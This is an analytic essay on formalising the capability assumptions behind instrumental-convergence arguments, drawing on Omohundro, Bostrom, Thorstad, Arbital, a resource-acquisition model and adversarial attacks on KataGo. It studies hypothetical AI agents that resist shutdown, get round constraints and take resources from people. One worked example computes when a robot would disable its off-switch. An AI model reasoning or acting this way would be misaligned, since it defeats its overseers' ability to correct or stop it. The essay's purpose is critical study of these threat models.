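# How to formally model the capability assumptions behind arguments about advanced AI agents' dispositions

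## The argument from capability to disposition, and what it assumes

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources. Writers on AI safety use it to argue that an advanced AI agent would tend to resist shutdown, gather resources and evade control across situations, whatever its designers had built it for. Such tendencies are called dispositions. The argument needs a premise about the agent's goals and also capability assumptions, which concern what the agent can find, predict, carry out or withstand. Decision theory and game theory, the mathematical study of choice by one agent and by several, offer ways to express these assumptions as quantities and work out how much the conclusion depends on each.

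In informal discussion, a capability assumption can get as little as half a sentence. On LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk publish, Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, criticized the model of resource gathering in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* because its agent knows the whole universe, depends on no hardware and owns resources that never decay. Neyer argued that a real machine would have none of these advantages. Its processors would fail, and it would need people to replace them. It might mistake a power station it relied on for spare material and wreck it. Even copying itself would be risky, since a faulty copy could become a rival. Neyer concluded that such a machine might treat the people around it very gently to avoid killing itself by accident.

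Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was not persuaded by Neyer's post. He commented that for most of these problems he tended to think "if I were an AGI, then I'd be able to solve this problem", and that he could easily imagine being nice to his own copies while defecting against everyone else. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) Another commenter, Aaro Salosensaari, replied that this reasoning relies on a great many unstated assumptions, and gave examples. A second copy in the same data centre uses the same electricity and chips as the first. An agent that understands the outside world poorly could fill every data centre it can reach and then have no spare computing power and no way to make more. To do without people, it would have to run chip factories and robots. Making sure that a copy keeps its maker's goals also looks a lot like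 the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, which writers on LessWrong consider very hard. Salosensaari allowed that an AGI might be able to do all this, but said that the claim needs an argument.

Ngo's remark reflects a reasonable idea: one can sometimes predict that a strong agent will succeed without knowing how. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. You would have to play as well as Deep Blue to predict its exact moves, but you can be confident that the stronger player will eventually win. That confidence depends on facts about chess, however, and even a perfect player loses from a lost position. The research group AI Impacts points out in its *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* that no machine can outplay people at tic-tac-toe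 within the rules. Imagining oneself as an AGI does not help much in deciding whether replacing the world's chip industry is more like chess or tic-tac-toe.

### Agents, goals and expected utility

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes artificial agents roughly as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means, as a person saving for a house values the savings. Decision theorists represent final goals by a utility function u, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers.

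Tarsney draws the agent's situation as a tree. At some forks the agent chooses, at others chance decides with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, here at each of its own forks (Tarsney's word for it is "strategy"). Once the agent has settled on a policy π, each outcome o has some probability P(o | π), and the policy's expected utility is the average value of the outcomes weighted by those probabilities:

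EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × u(o), summed over all outcomes o.

An optimal agent always chooses an available option with the highest expected utility. Suppose a chess robot gets a utility of 60 from the games it plays if it lets its owner switch it off every night. If it tries to disable the switch, it gets 100 if the attempt works and 0 if the owner catches it and scraps it. If the attempt works with probability s, trying has an expected utility of 100s. The robot therefore resists shutdown when s is above 0.6 and allows it when s is below 0.6, although its goal is the same in both cases.

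Tarsney calls expected-utility maximisation a substantive assumption, though one about how an agent chooses its means and compatible with any ranking of outcomes. The decision tree carries further, less obvious assumptions. Its branches are a premise about what the agent can do, and the probabilities at its chance forks are partly premises about how well the agent's attempts go. An agent that always picks the best policy has also, in effect, surveyed the whole tree without error, which real systems do not do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on restricting the agency of AI systems, starts from the textbook agent that maximises expected utility, but acknowledges that in practice an actor can do so only approximately and still count as an agent.

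Many models pay the agent a reward r at every step instead of one prize at the end. They then need a discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. An unending stream of rewards that starts now is worth

r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ),

which comes to 10r when γ = 0.9 and only 2r when γ = 0.5. Shutdown straight after the first reward therefore costs the patient agent 9r and the impatient one r. Patience in this sense belongs with what the agent wants. Making the impatient agent cleverer would not by itself give it any more of a stake in the distant future.

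### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's two theses

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its early form. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. These include drives to improve themselves, to protect themselves and their utility functions, and to acquire resources. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduced each drive to a conditional about chess. If an agent's goal is to play good chess, and it will play none once it is turned off, then it should try to prevent that. If more resources would help it play better, it should try to get more. Omohundro set aside a few "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, as irrelevant to most real systems.

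These sentences give a reason for the machine to try, but they don't establish whether it would succeed. Omohundro took up that question in a March 2008 talk. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he said that an intelligent machine blocked from rewriting its own code "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". If designers gave it a revulsion against changing itself, it might build proxy agents to do the computing it could not do, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and change that. "There are a million ways to get around constraints," he said, a point Ngo made again fourteen years later. Omohundro describes two of these ways and relies on the machine's intelligence to find the others, without estimating what they would require or how likely they are to work.

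In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom separates what an AI would want from what it would find useful. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about the decimals of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list of such means, which resembles Omohundro's, includes survival, stable goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

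Bostrom states his assumptions about capability more explicitly than Omohundro does. He writes that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, so he concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence whose instrumental reasoning far exceeds any human's. He adds that agents without the technology to acquire resources efficiently may find the investment not worth making, and that an agent with similarly powerful rivals may find that they have already taken everything. The pi-calculating machine cooperates with people as long as it expects to get more digits that way, and turns on them once it expects to get more by destroying them. Bostrom therefore predicts a conditional disposition for the machine, one that depends in large part on what the machine is able to do.

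### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Bostrom's thesis contains an inference from "these means would help" to "agents will pursue them", which the philosopher David Thorstad thinks needs defending. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that some means would raise the chance of success for many goals in many situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An argument for existential catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but much of what its defenders write supports only Goal Realization.

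Thorstad illustrates the gap with money. It would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. His other goals can restrain him even when he is capable of the robbery. Lack of capability can also be a restraint, since a man with no scruples still has good reason to leave the bank alone if he cannot open the vault or get out of town afterwards. Thorstad mentions both restraints when he explains why hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. People expect to fail, and most of them also find the prospect unappealing. A prediction that AI agents will seek such power has to assume that neither restraint will stop them.

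Tarsney explicitly says that this takes more than instrumental convergence. One further premise is that developers can hardly be very confident, before they deploy an agent, that they have trained a default tendency out of it. Another is that an agent with superhuman capabilities that values power would be catastrophically dangerous, partly because it would probably succeed. That likely success is a separate assumption, which doesn't follow from the agent's goal or from the usefulness of power.

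### The chain of premises

Laid out link by link, the argument from capability to disposition goes like this:

1. **Goal.** The agent has a final goal that some further means, such as staying switched on, would serve.
2. **Existence.** Among the courses open to the agent there is one that would serve the goal better, if it worked, than going along with people.
3. **Discovery.** The agent finds this course and sees what it would bring.
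4. **Execution.** The course is likely to work, in spite of people who oppose it and in spite of accidents.
5. **Comparison.** With its risks and costs counted in, the course has a higher expected utility than cooperating.
6. **Disposition.** So the agent is disposed to take it.

Goal is a premise about what the agent wants. Discovery and Execution are about capability. Existence is mostly about capability too, though the goal determines what counts as better. Comparison involves both, because it combines the size of the prize with the chance of winning it. The last step also assumes that the agent reliably acts on the comparison. Since a disposition is a tendency across situations, Existence through Comparison must hold in a good range of them.

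When Ngo says "I'd be able to solve this problem", he asserts Existence, Discovery and Execution, but not Comparison, which Neyer raised next. Neyer did not doubt that an AGI could solve many of these problems, but he asked which solution would take the fewest resources, given that people already repair themselves and run a global supply chain.

A post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), challenges Existence more bluntly. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers defined, so no amount of computing power could lead it to tactics outside the game. This seems right for a program that only searches chess positions, and it counts against Omohundro's choice of example. The argument has less force against the language agents Tarsney describes, in which a person states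 an objective in ordinary words, a language model writes a plan, and software carries it out, because nobody has listed in advance the moves such a plan may contain. AI Impacts suggests that some tasks may have few improvements left to find. For example, people may already get most of the possible value out of forks, and a machine that improved forks twice as fast as human designers would still not make them twice as good.

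An agent needs more than general cleverness to discover that computing power is useful. According to Arbital, it has to understand that it is itself a program that achieves more on more hardware. The same entry allows that this insight may be unnecessary, because training could reward whatever behaviour happened to follow an increase in computing power and so make that behaviour persist.

Execution depends as much on the opposition as on the agent. AI Impacts argues that an AI agent should be compared with people who have the latest technology, including other AI systems, and that intelligence is only one of several things that help in gaining power. Execution can also fail even though the agent has the disposition, because the agent acts on its own estimate of its chances. Salosensaari imagined a machine that wrongly believes it can run chip production better than the present economy does,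 acts on that belief, and does great damage in the process.

Comparison requires more than showing that a means would help. In Arbital's example, paying $20,000 for a plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but you wouldn't do it if another seller asked $400. Calling a means convergent therefore assumes that no alternative serves most goals better. The entry applies the same reasoning to a machine that maximises paperclips. If the machine could make 10^55 paperclips by expanding without regard for people, and fewer by trading with people and respecting their property, then respecting property is not its best policy. The arithmetic is fine, but the figure of 10^55 is for an "initially unopposed" superintelligence, so the example already assumes a good part of Execution.

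Formal models replace these premises with quantities that a modeller can fix or vary. The agent's option set corresponds to Existence, the quality of its search and choice to Discovery and to acting on the comparison, and its chance of success to Execution. The agent's independence from humans affects how long it could last after breaking with them and how much it would lose by doing so. Knowledge that the humans lack affects whether they can see a break coming and what the agent can gain while it stays under their supervision.

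| Quantity | What it measures | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Option set | Everything the agent could bring about from its position, including gambles over outcomes | A shopper without a car cannot use the cheap warehouse outside town, however shrewd she is |
| Quality of search and choice | How reliably the agent finds the better options and picks them | Two travellers read the same timetable, and one misses the connection that saves an hour |
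| Chance of success | How likely a chosen course is to work against opposition and accident | A climber on the best route up a cliff may still fall |
| Independence from humans | The fraction of its output the agent could still produce without human labour, institutions and infrastructure | A restaurant owner who sacks the kitchen staff had better be able to cook |
| Knowledge the humans lack | What the agent knows about itself, its actions or the world that the people in charge do not | A mechanic knows whether the brakes need replacing, and the customer has to take his word |

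## What it means to do at least as well as any human

Many predictions about advanced agents rest on a comparison with people. A person can see within five minutes that a chess robot would play more games if it stayed switched on, so a much cleverer machine will presumably see it too. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* turns this comparison into a definition. An agent is efficient relative to some people in a domain if it never makes a real error there that those people could systematically predict.

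The definition treats beliefs and plans separately. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction in which its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star might be well off, but you should not be able to say beforehand that it will be 10% too high. The superintelligence could follow the same reasoning that led you to expect that error, and would already have corrected the figure. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of in the same domain.

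### A floor under the agent's performance

Take a group of people H and a domain, and let Π(H) be the set of policies in that domain that these people can think of and that the agent could carry out. An agent that follows the policy π* is instrumentally efficient relative to H if

EU(π*) ≥ EU(π) for every policy π in Π(H).

The utilities here are the agent's own, so a machine that values only paperclips is not inefficient just because it makes people miserable. If the probabilities were also the agent's own, Salosensaari's imagined machine would pass the test, because it picks the best policy by its own estimates, even though it overrates its skill at chip production. The inequality must therefore use probabilities at least as accurate as any that the people could supply, and an agent that is badly wrong about the world will have trouble satisfying it.

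The chess robot from the previous section gets 60 if it allows shutdown and 100 × s if it tries to disable the switch. Suppose s is 0.5, so trying is worth 50. Suppose also that somebody thinks of a third plan, worth 70, in which the robot persuades its owner to leave it on at weekends. An efficient robot will then follow some policy worth at least 70.

We can now answer someone who predicts that the robot will go for the switch. Arbital gives the general form of the answer, using a machine that maximises paperclips. If someone claims that the machine will do X, but we can think of a strategy Y that seems to make more paperclips, then either the machine will not do X, or Y has a flaw that we missed, or X works better than it seems to. For the robot, this last possibility would mean that s is really at least 0.7.

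Arbital usually advises leaving out the two exceptions and just saying that the machine wouldn't do X because Y makes more paperclips. That may be good practice when arguing with someone who favours X. But a modeller should keep the exceptions, because an agent that knows more than we do might have found a flaw in Y that we have missed.

Writers on AI safety can use this inference against optimistic predictions. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an AI that is efficient relative to human civilization would find any strange alternative to cooperation that a human could find. The inference also works against pessimistic predictions. Suppose Neyer is right that keeping people around is the way for a machine to keep its processors running with the fewest resources. If we can see that, an efficient machine will not choose a plan that is worse by its own goals. Someone who still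 expects it to break with humans has to explain what is wrong with Neyer's plan, or why the break would serve the machine's goals better than it appears to.

The inequality doesn't determine which method the agent will use, since any policy above the floor satisfies it. The robot might persuade its owner or do something worth 90 that nobody in H has thought of.

Efficiency also doesn't imply that a good solution exists. If every plan that people can think of for replacing the world's chip industry within a year is hopeless, an agent with no good plan of its own still counts as efficient. So Ngo's "I'd be able to solve this problem" requires the agent to do better than people, and by enough to succeed, while efficiency only rules out doing worse.

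An agent that is efficient in one domain may not be efficient in another. For example, an agent that is efficient at engineering but poor at predicting people could draw up an excellent plan for a chip factory but misjudge whether anyone would let it build one.

Arbital points out two easily overlooked requirements. The agent must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that people or their institutions use. If the true hypothesis were sometimes one that we can consider and the agent cannot, we would make better predictions in those cases. The agent must also be able to search at least as wide a space of strategies as we can. The chess program in the Utrecht post fails this second requirement when the problem is how to stay switched on, because it considers only legal chess moves.

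### Degrees of superiority

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* places efficiency on a scale of ability relative to humans, with dated examples mostly from computer chess.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its operators cannot do | Chess programs in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | It is clearly weaker but has some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
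| Par-human | It wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | It performs as well as exceptionally competent people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | It always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Chess programs around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | It does better by orders of magnitude, or wins in ways that shock experts | Computer arithmetic; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
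| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Checkers programs in 2007 |

The order can change from one domain to another. In tic-tac-toe, optimal play is not superhuman. In a richer game, an AI can be strongly superhuman without being efficient if its play shocks the masters but still includes occasional moves they can see are wrong.

The date given for when chess programs became efficient is shaky, because it rests on an impression that teams of a human and a program had begun to lose to programs playing alone, and the entry includes a request for a citation. Arbital's entry on efficiency is more cautious. According to that entry, even modern chess programs are not so far ahead that every apparent mistake must actually be a good move. Both entries could be right. Suppose a grandmaster objects to one in fifty of a program's moves and is right about a tenth of those. The program would probably play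 worse if it always followed his advice, even though some of the moves he objected to were real mistakes. Whether it counts as efficient then depends on whether we judge it over whole games or move by move.

A lower level on the scale is enough for many purposes. Arbital suggests that a high-human AI will probably see the strategies a human sees in its domain, whereas a par-human AI might miss some of them. The optimal agent of decision theory is a much stronger idealisation than either.

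A related idea concerns how far above the floor an agent might get. Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot effectively imagine or search the policies open to it, so it can do things they didn't think of. In the strong form, people don't know all the rules of the domain and might not recognise the agent's solution even if somebody described it to them beforehand. Arbital compares them to a person in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. Some models of contracts include a similar failure to conceive of an option, called unawareness.

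Whether such surprises are likely depends on the domain. A problem is rich, in Arbital's sense, if more computing power keeps improving on the best solution so far. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich because one can search every possible game, but tic-tac-toe against an actual person might be, since one could also bribe or distract them. Some very hard problems are not rich either. If the only good solution is surrounded by equally bad ones, a searcher can't tell whether it is getting closer, and an advanced agent might do no better than a human.

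Arbital infers that we may not be able to put a low upper bound on how well a strongly uncontainable agent could do. This is fair, but it is far from an estimate of success. The eleventh-century reader could not have ruled out either the air conditioner, which works, or a perpetual motion machine, which does not. Ignorance of the agent's plans therefore does not give us a value for s, which has to come from knowledge of the domain.

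### Markets, chess programs and corporations

The best everyday example of epistemic efficiency is the short-term price of a heavily traded share. Arbital argues that anyone who thinks they can reliably predict 10% changes in the share prices of large American companies over a month is mistaken. Prices can still be wrong, and they sometimes correct sharply, but nobody can reliably predict when. If a trader earns steady money from a simple scheme of selling options, we suspect that a large loss will one day wipe out the profit. Arbital recommends being at least as suspicious of a person who claims to out-predict an efficient agent as of an uncle who boasts about his profits on General Motors shares.

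The efficiency of market prices, however, is not a precedent for instrumental efficiency, which is about plans. Nobody knows how to put a hundred million dollars into a market and get a nuclear plant design at least as good as any a person could have proposed.

An ordinary chess player should regard a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient relative to herself. If the program makes a move she did not expect, she should conclude that the move is very strong or that the one she expected was worse than she thought. Explanations such as "the program likes to move its pawns" don't help her. A grandmaster with hours to think should be less confident in that conclusion, so the definition has to specify whom the program is being compared with.

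Corporations fail both tests. People can often see that a company is making a mistake by its own standards, such as keeping a bad chief executive, and the mistake may go on for years. Arbital's evidence is that share prices commonly rise as soon as a company fires such an executive. The error persists because traders who notice a bad executive can't profit from removing him the way they can profit from correcting a wrong price. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that nobody has a method for combining many people's strategic judgement into an instrumentally efficient whole.

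Market prices are hard to beat because many people make money by finding errors in them. For an AI agent to be as hard to beat, something in its training or its own reasoning has to find its errors just as thoroughly.

### Do the arguments need so strong a property?

A commenter on Arbital's entry on efficiency objected that very few arguments about superintelligence rest on epistemic efficiency, which means roughly being "smarter in every way". People who worry about AI usually have in mind systems that are smarter in some ways. The commenter argued that becoming smarter in every way doesn't fundamentally change the safety problem or the economic value of AI, only how hard it would be for humans to do anything useful. On this view, efficiency is enough to produce many interesting phenomena, but almost none of them require it. The commenter added that assuming an agent is smarter in every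 way makes the safety problem easier.

The reply on Arbital defends the concept by arguing that efficiency is very plausible given enough cognitive power, and that it separates the superintelligences that matter from weaker things like corporations. It also provides a short answer to people who say that a very capable AI will do X to reach some goal when a human can think of a better way. But the reply concedes that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

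The objection seems right about what an agent will notice. Arbital itself describes efficiency as sufficient but not necessary for seeing the logic of a convergent strategy. It suggests that to resist an off-switch, an AI would need to know that it is a computer with a switch and be able to reason from goals to actions across different domains, neither of which requires matching people at everything. A commenter on that entry similarly complains that discussions of AI safety alternate between extremely powerful agents and agents that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, although many of the hard problems arise for the latter.

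Predicting what an agent will *not* do requires stronger assumptions about its capabilities. To predict that a machine will not attempt a hopeless takeover, or will not destroy the power station it depends on, we have to assume that it makes no such mistakes. This means assuming that it is close to efficient, at least in the domain of the mistake. The short answer defended in the Arbital reply is a prediction of this kind.

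Another comment contains an attempted proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. Suppose humans could predict some remaining error in its estimates. Predicting one's own errors is itself a task, and superintelligences are by definition better at tasks than humans, so the superintelligence could predict the error too. It would then know that it was biased and would correct itself, which contradicts the supposition. The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the definition, which includes superiority at finding one's own mistakes. The argument doesn't establish whether an agent superior at everything else would also have that ability. The reply to the first commenter includes a related assumption, that an AI which is not efficient at chess cannot even play superhuman chess.

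### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Go offers a way to test these assumptions. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure then tries possible continuations. The program learned by playing against itself, which should remove any weakness that is easy to find, since it would keep making the program lose games.

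Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses that had survived this training. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary started from random play and could make only the moves available to an ordinary player, but it could also submit any position to KataGo's network and use the output to predict KataGo's replies when it searched ahead. The researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

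Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points under the rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. These wins could be attributed to a quirk of the rules. When the researchers forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

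When the researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program, the new adversary used a different trick. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. Training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The table gives its results. KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines for each move.

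| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early passing blocked | No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| Early passing blocked | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, so it must beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

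People could learn the trick as well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players used the trick against several other leading programs. Wang and colleagues also summarise a concurrent study by Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a replica of AlphaZero in a similar way and won 90% of games when it played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

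KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The original adversary gradually stopped working, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, with about half as much computing as before. Using a slightly different version of the trick, it won 47% of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. Each gain in win rate took more computing than it had against the older networks, and the researchers think it plausible that much more training of this kind would make the computing needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive.

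These games show that a program can be superhuman without being efficient. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of each game, often until one move before the capture. Anyone who knew the trick could have predicted the direction of that error, so KataGo was not epistemically efficient relative to them. It was not instrumentally efficient either, because it made severe mistakes that a human would have avoided. The Go expert was far weaker than KataGo at Go but better at predicting this mistake, a combination that the proof excludes by definition.

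An excellent record can hide such a flaw. Imagine a program that always loses once a certain kind of position arises and otherwise always wins. If the position arises in one ordinary game in a thousand, the program wins 99.9% of its games. Against an opponent who can create the position in nine games out of ten, it wins 10%. The 99.9% figure is an average over the positions that ordinary opponents produce, but efficiency requires the program to do as well as people would in the positions that people can steer it into.

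Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo's network was also fixed, so it could not learn from its defeats during the attack, and the researchers could practise against a copy of it without limit. As far as they know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses since KataGo's publication in 2019, although many enthusiasts and professionals used the program. Human players learned the ring trick only after another machine had found it. The group H in the inequality therefore has to include people's tools and their access to the agent.

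The Go results only slightly weaken Discovery in the previous section's chain of premises. KataGo finds excellent moves in nearly all ordinary positions, and an agent with equally strange blind spots might still recognize that staying switched on is useful. The results weaken Execution more, because a plan to resist people has to work against opponents who are looking for the agent's weak points. If s is estimated from the agent's record against people who weren't looking for those weak points, the estimate is likely to be too high.

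## A model of resource acquisition

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* models an agent that always follows the best strategy open to it, so the agent could not have a blind spot like KataGo's. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to test competing predictions about such an agent. Omohundro and Bostrom expected it to gather resources even when this harms people. Critics expected it to leave people alone, because the universe has plenty of resources elsewhere, or to trade with them, because trade would benefit it. The model lets us work out when each prediction would be correct.

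### Regions, actions and resources

The model divides the universe into n regions. Region i is always in some state xᵢ. (The paper's letter for a state is s, which already stands for the chance of success.) Time runs in steps, and each step goes as follows:

1. The agent sends some of its resources to each region and may keep others idle.
2. The resources in a region determine which actions the agent can take there. At least one action needs no resources.
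3. The agent's action changes the region's state and may use up, return or produce resources.
4. The agent starts the next step with its idle resources and whatever it got back from the regions.

Resources include energy and matter, as well as any machine or technique that lets the agent take new actions. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources.

After the last action, the agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions:

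u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

Utility depends only on the final states, so the agent has no discount factor. Actions are deterministic, so the agent picks the feasible sequence of actions and allocations with the highest utility. It is *indifferent* to region i if uᵢ has the same value in every state. Its only reason to act in such a region is to get resources for use elsewhere.

A simple model universe has two regions, a workshop and a forest, and an agent that is indifferent to the forest. The agent has 10 units of energy and can turn each unit into one paperclip in the workshop. Clearing the forest takes 2 units and yields 5 units as firewood. If the agent leaves the forest standing, it makes 10 paperclips. If it clears the forest first, it makes 10 − 2 + 5 = 13, so it clears the forest. If clearing took 6 units, the agent would make only 9 paperclips that way, so it would leave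 the forest standing.

### Cheap lunches

The theorems generalise this arithmetic using a few definitions. An action is *null* if it brings in no new resources. It *preserves resources* if the agent gets back at least everything it put in. A *cheap lunch* is a course of action in one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one is non-null. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy for the other regions if it uses only resources that this strategy leaves idle.

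Clearing the forest for 2 units is a cheap lunch if we treat the whole job as one step. The paper's example is solar panels, which take energy to build and return it later. Strictly, the definition excludes panels that return the energy over several steps, because every action has to return what the agent put into it. A modeller has to combine building the panels and recovering the energy into one long step.

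**Theorem 1.** If the agent is indifferent to region i, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

The agent loses nothing by taking the region's resources, since it gets back what it spent in time to use it elsewhere and doesn't care what happens to the region. But it may not gain anything either. If the workshop has only enough wire for ten paperclips, the firewood is useless and leaving the forest alone is just as good.

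**Theorem 2.** Let u₀ be the highest utility the agent can reach outside region i without any resources from region i. Suppose there is a strategy π for the other regions and a cheap lunch in region i such that

1. the lunch is compatible with π,
2. the lunch supplies the extra resources that π needs, and
3. u(π) > u₀.

Then, if the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

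An agent that takes only null actions in region i gets nothing new from it, so its utility from outside the region is at most u₀. The region itself adds a constant k whatever its state, so the total is at most u₀ + k. Combining the lunch with π gives u(π) + k, which is higher, so a strategy that takes nothing from the region cannot be optimal. In the forest example, u₀ is 10 and u(π) is 13.

A non-null action can be mild. Suppose clearing the forest uses up 6 units of resources, while picking up fallen branches uses up none and yields 1 unit. Every optimal strategy then includes picking up branches, as Theorem 2 requires, and none includes clearing the forest. Buying wood from the forest's owners would also be a non-null action.

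Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw a stronger conclusion in their discussion, that the agent will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever this yields net resources. Repeating the argument gives this conclusion, because an optimal strategy cannot leave behind resources that would be useful elsewhere and exceed what it takes to extract them. How much of the region the agent strips depends on how many resources extraction uses. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the model therefore does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since most actors sometimes can and should move resources from one region to another.

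### Where the capability comes in

Benson-Tilsen and Soares want to describe what a sufficiently powerful agent would do in certain scenarios, "assuming it could find some way to do it". That clause contains most of the capability assumption. Theorem 2 assumes that a suitable cheap lunch exists, which is the premise called Existence in the chain from capability to disposition. By definition, the agent picks the best of all feasible strategies, so it cannot overlook the cheap lunch, and this gives us Discovery. Execution follows from the rule that every action has one certain result. The theorem adds Comparison to these three premises.

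The paper acknowledges that assuming a system can maximise expected utility amounts to assuming it is more or less omniscient, and that the model isn't suited to determining when an agent with limited reasoning would start to behave this way. It still predicts that a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates the ideal would strip the same regions "if it could figure out how to do so", which is the Discovery assumption again.

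They do give some evidence for Existence. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and plants and other biomass hold on the order of 10⁸ joules more per square metre, or about ten days' worth of sunlight. They find it implausible that taking this energy would use more resources than it is worth, given how readily people have gained a surplus from the Earth. But these figures describe only the yield. People obtain their surplus with the labour of billions and an economy built around it, and a machine without them might have to use far more resources.

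Their answer to the critics who point to the resources of space is more convincing. Even if the asteroid belt has far more energy, the agent will also want the forest as long as harvesting it yields more resources than it uses. Suppose the agent's 2 idle units would bring in 8 units from an asteroid. It will start with the asteroid and then come back for the forest, since in the model it can act in every region and loses nothing by waiting.

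### Resistance, trade and delay

In the original model, every action succeeds, so we have to add resistance. Suppose people defend the forest, and clearing it succeeds only with probability s, while the agent uses up the 2 units either way. If the agent tries to clear the forest, its expected number of paperclips is 10 − 2 + 5s, which is more than 10 if s is above 2/5. In general, if clearing uses C units and yields Y when it succeeds, attempting it raises the expected number of paperclips when s > C/Y.

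The defenders might also destroy some of the agent's energy after a failed attempt, or the owners might offer to sell the wood. The next table shows how these possibilities change the break-even probability.

| Situation | The agent clears the forest if | Break-even s |
|---|---|---|
| People resist | 5s − 2 > 0 | 0.40 |
| A failed attempt also loses the agent 4 units | 5s − 2 − 4(1 − s) > 0 | 0.67 |
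| People resist, but would sell the wood at a sure gain of 2 to the agent | 5s − 2 > 2 | 0.80 |
| Retaliation and the offer of a sale together | 5s − 2 − 4(1 − s) > 2 | 0.89 |

This agrees with Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose agent trades only as long as it gains more that way than by force or other means. They accept some critics' argument that trade may well be the easiest way to get resources from people, but only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. In the forest example, an agent with s = 1 takes the wood and gains 3, while an agent with s = 0.7 does better to buy it. The price is fixed here, although real owners could bargain over it.

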